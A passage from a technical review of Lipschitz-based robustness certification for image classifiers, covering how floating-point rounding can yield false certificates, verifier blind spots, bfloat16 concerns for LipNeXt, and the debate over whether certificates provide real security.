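Tobler et al. acknowledge that their proof assumes the network computes with real numbers. Actual networks use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant binary digits, and round after each operation. The usual format, float32, has 24 digits, so one rounding changes a result by at most about one part in 17 million. Float64 has 53 digits and float16 has 11.

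A network that rounds is not a Lipschitz function, because rounding can shift its output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Lipschitz bounds usually overstate a network's sensitivity, but this slack does not always cover rounding error. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested the three networks in the table above and found false certificates from the verified program. At float32, they occurred only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the standard radii, a search around the certified test pictures found none.

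The result changed when Murray altered the biases. Large biases that cancel in exact arithmetic don't change the Lipschitz constant and hardly affect the predictions, but they make the rounding errors about a million times larger. The altered MNIST network still had 98.33% clean accuracy, and the verified program certified 9,549 test pictures at ε = 0.3. For 24 of them, Murray found a picture within that radius that the network labeled differently. The altered Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks had 204 and 370 false certificates, or 2.5% and 7.9% of their certificates. These are minimum counts, since the search could have missed others.

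Murray's remedy keeps the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and bounds the rounding separately. Let E₁ be the most that rounding can change the lead of the predicted class at the input x, and E₂ the most it can change the lead anywhere within ε of x. The argument for a rival class j takes three steps:

1. The exact lead at x is at least the computed lead minus E₁.
2. The exact lead at any point within ε is lower by at most ε · K_yj, where K_yj is the class-pair bound.
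3. The computed lead at that point is lower by at most another E₂.

The prediction is safe if the computed lead exceeds ε · K_yj + E₁ + E₂ for every rival. In the running example, the lead over the runner-up is 1.5 and K_yj = √2, so certifying ε = 0.5 leaves 0.79 for rounding error, while certifying ε = 1.05 leaves only 0.015.

The method computes E₁ and E₂ layer by layer. Each layer multiplies the error it receives by roughly its spectral norm and adds new error, which grows with the number of inputs per neuron and the size of the numbers it processes. A separate check rules out numbers too large for the format. The bounds hold regardless of the order in which the hardware adds terms.

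Murray also ran Gram iteration in float64, with a proven allowance for rounding, and computed the CIFAR-10 norms in 19.5 seconds. The table shows the share of test inputs certified. For the last column, Murray first ran each network in float64 as well, and used the measurements to tighten the rounding bounds.

| Dataset | ε | Assuming exact arithmetic | Allowing for float32 rounding | With float64 measurements |
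|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| EMNIST characters, 62 classes | 0.3 | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The CIFAR-10 and EMNIST networks have the same architecture, so network size doesn't explain the much larger loss of certificates on CIFAR-10. Murray attributes it to the ratio of input length to radius, which is 207 on CIFAR-10 and 35 on EMNIST. Longer inputs produce larger rounding errors, and a smaller radius leaves a smaller margin to absorb them. In float64, no network lost any certificates to the allowance for rounding.

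Murray proved the theory in Rocq, a proof checker, but the certifier itself is an unverified Python program. Tobler et al., by contrast, verified their program but assumed an idealised network.

### The same network on different machines

The result of a floating-point sum can depend on the order of the additions. In float32, evaluating 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0, because the format cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1, while 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. The order a network uses depends on the processor, the software library and even the batch size.

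Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built digit classifiers with hidden components that react to floating-point precision or the order of addition. One classified 98.11% of the test pictures correctly in float32 and 0.11% in float64. Eight well-known verifiers all missed the component that reacts to precision and the hardest of the three that react to the order of addition. The verifiers correctly bound the network as computed in exact arithmetic, but the deployed network can behave differently.

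None of these verifiers uses a global Lipschitz bound. The hidden components rely on enormous weights, which would also make the product of the layers' norms enormous, so a Lipschitz certifier would probably not certify these networks. The bound gives no such protection against biases, which don't affect the Lipschitz constant and which Murray used to obtain false certificates.

### What 16-bit training means for LipNeXt

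Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt in bfloat16, which has only 8 significant binary digits, so a single rounding can change a number by up to one part in 256. Brau and colleagues warn that the validity of LipNeXt's Lipschitz constant therefore depends on the arithmetic used throughout the pipeline.

Truncating the series in the weight updates is a minor concern. If an update matrix is skew-symmetric, as intended, the shortest series stretches vectors by at most about two parts in ten million per step, and the longer ones shrink them slightly. Hu and colleagues' correction after every pass through the data repairs the stored weights, but it doesn't affect rounding when the network runs.

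The number format used for predictions matters more. Between 2 and 4, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 1/64 apart. Even if a network computed its logits exactly, rounding two of them to this format could shift the margin by 1/64, about 8% of the 0.2 margin needed to certify a radius of 36/255. Rounding inside the network adds to this.

Murray's experiments did not include bfloat16, but in float16 the false certificates reached radii of 0.009, and the radii grew roughly in line with the rounding error. Bfloat16 rounds eight times more coarsely, which suggests radii of up to about 0.07, half of 36/255. This estimate extrapolates from small networks and from inputs chosen to lie close to the boundary, so it is little guide to how many ordinary pictures would be affected.

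In its present form, Murray's certifier couldn't check the networks from the LipNeXt scaling tests. It rejects any layer in which the number of inputs times the largest relative rounding error is 1 or more. In bfloat16, that rules out layers with 256 or more inputs, and the matrices in those tests had at least 1,024.

Even float32 may be too imprecise. For a 1,024-wide orthogonal matrix with evenly spread entries and a mid-grey 224 × 224 picture, Murray's formula gives a rounding allowance of about 0.3. That exceeds the margin required at a radius of 36/255, and a 32-block network multiplies by 96 such matrices. In float64 the allowance is about 500 million times smaller.

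These are worst-case figures, and they assume that the hardware rounds every intermediate sum to the working format. Many processors instead add up 16-bit products in float32, a case Murray leaves to future work. A useless bound doesn't show that LipNeXt's certificates are false. Running the finished network in float64 would bring it much closer to the exact arithmetic the theorem assumes, but would give up some of the speed of 16-bit arithmetic.

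### Certificates and security

A correct certificate may still be of little use against the attack someone faces. Brightening every colour value of a CIFAR-10 picture by 10 of its 255 levels hardly changes what a person sees, but it is an ℓ2 change of about 2.2, some 15 times the usual radius. Cullen and colleagues also point to rotations and shifts, which ℓp certificates are unlikely to cover, and to other kinds of attack, such as planting backdoors during training or stealing the model.

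A certificate in one norm protects only partly against attacks measured in another. For example, an ℓ∞ certificate at 8/255 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 8/255, less than a quarter of the common ℓ2 benchmark radius of 36/255, because an ℓ2 attacker can put the whole change into one input value.

A certified prediction can also be wrong. Cullen and colleagues give the extreme case of a classifier that returns the same class for every input, so it can certify all of them despite its poor accuracy. They also warn that certificates can help an attacker, since a certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, and recommend giving certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. This restriction helps less with Lipschitz networks if the attacker has the weights and can compute the radius from them.

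Cullen et al. worry most about how people will understand the word "certified". A company that believes its model is guaranteed robust may neglect other protections, and Cullen et al. fear that today's certificates provide more "security theater" than security. They ask researchers to state the limits of each guarantee, explain what a radius means for the data at hand, and write code that others can audit. The flaws that Tobler et al. found support the request for auditable code.

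Cullen and colleagues accept that a partial improvement is still an improvement, but think the false sense of security may outweigh the benefit. Mangal and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that nobody can formally define when two pictures mean the same thing to a person, so a proof needs a simpler condition. They concede that few practitioners use certified defences and that researchers have hardly studied whether a robust model makes the larger system safer.

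The two groups disagree more about how people will use the mathematics than about the mathematics itself. Mangal and colleagues' strongest argument is that certification ends the cycle in which each new defence is broken by a stronger attack. If L is a valid bound and the certifier allows for rounding, no future attack can change a certified prediction by moving the input less than ε. Attackers have to make larger changes or changes of a different kind, which require other defences.
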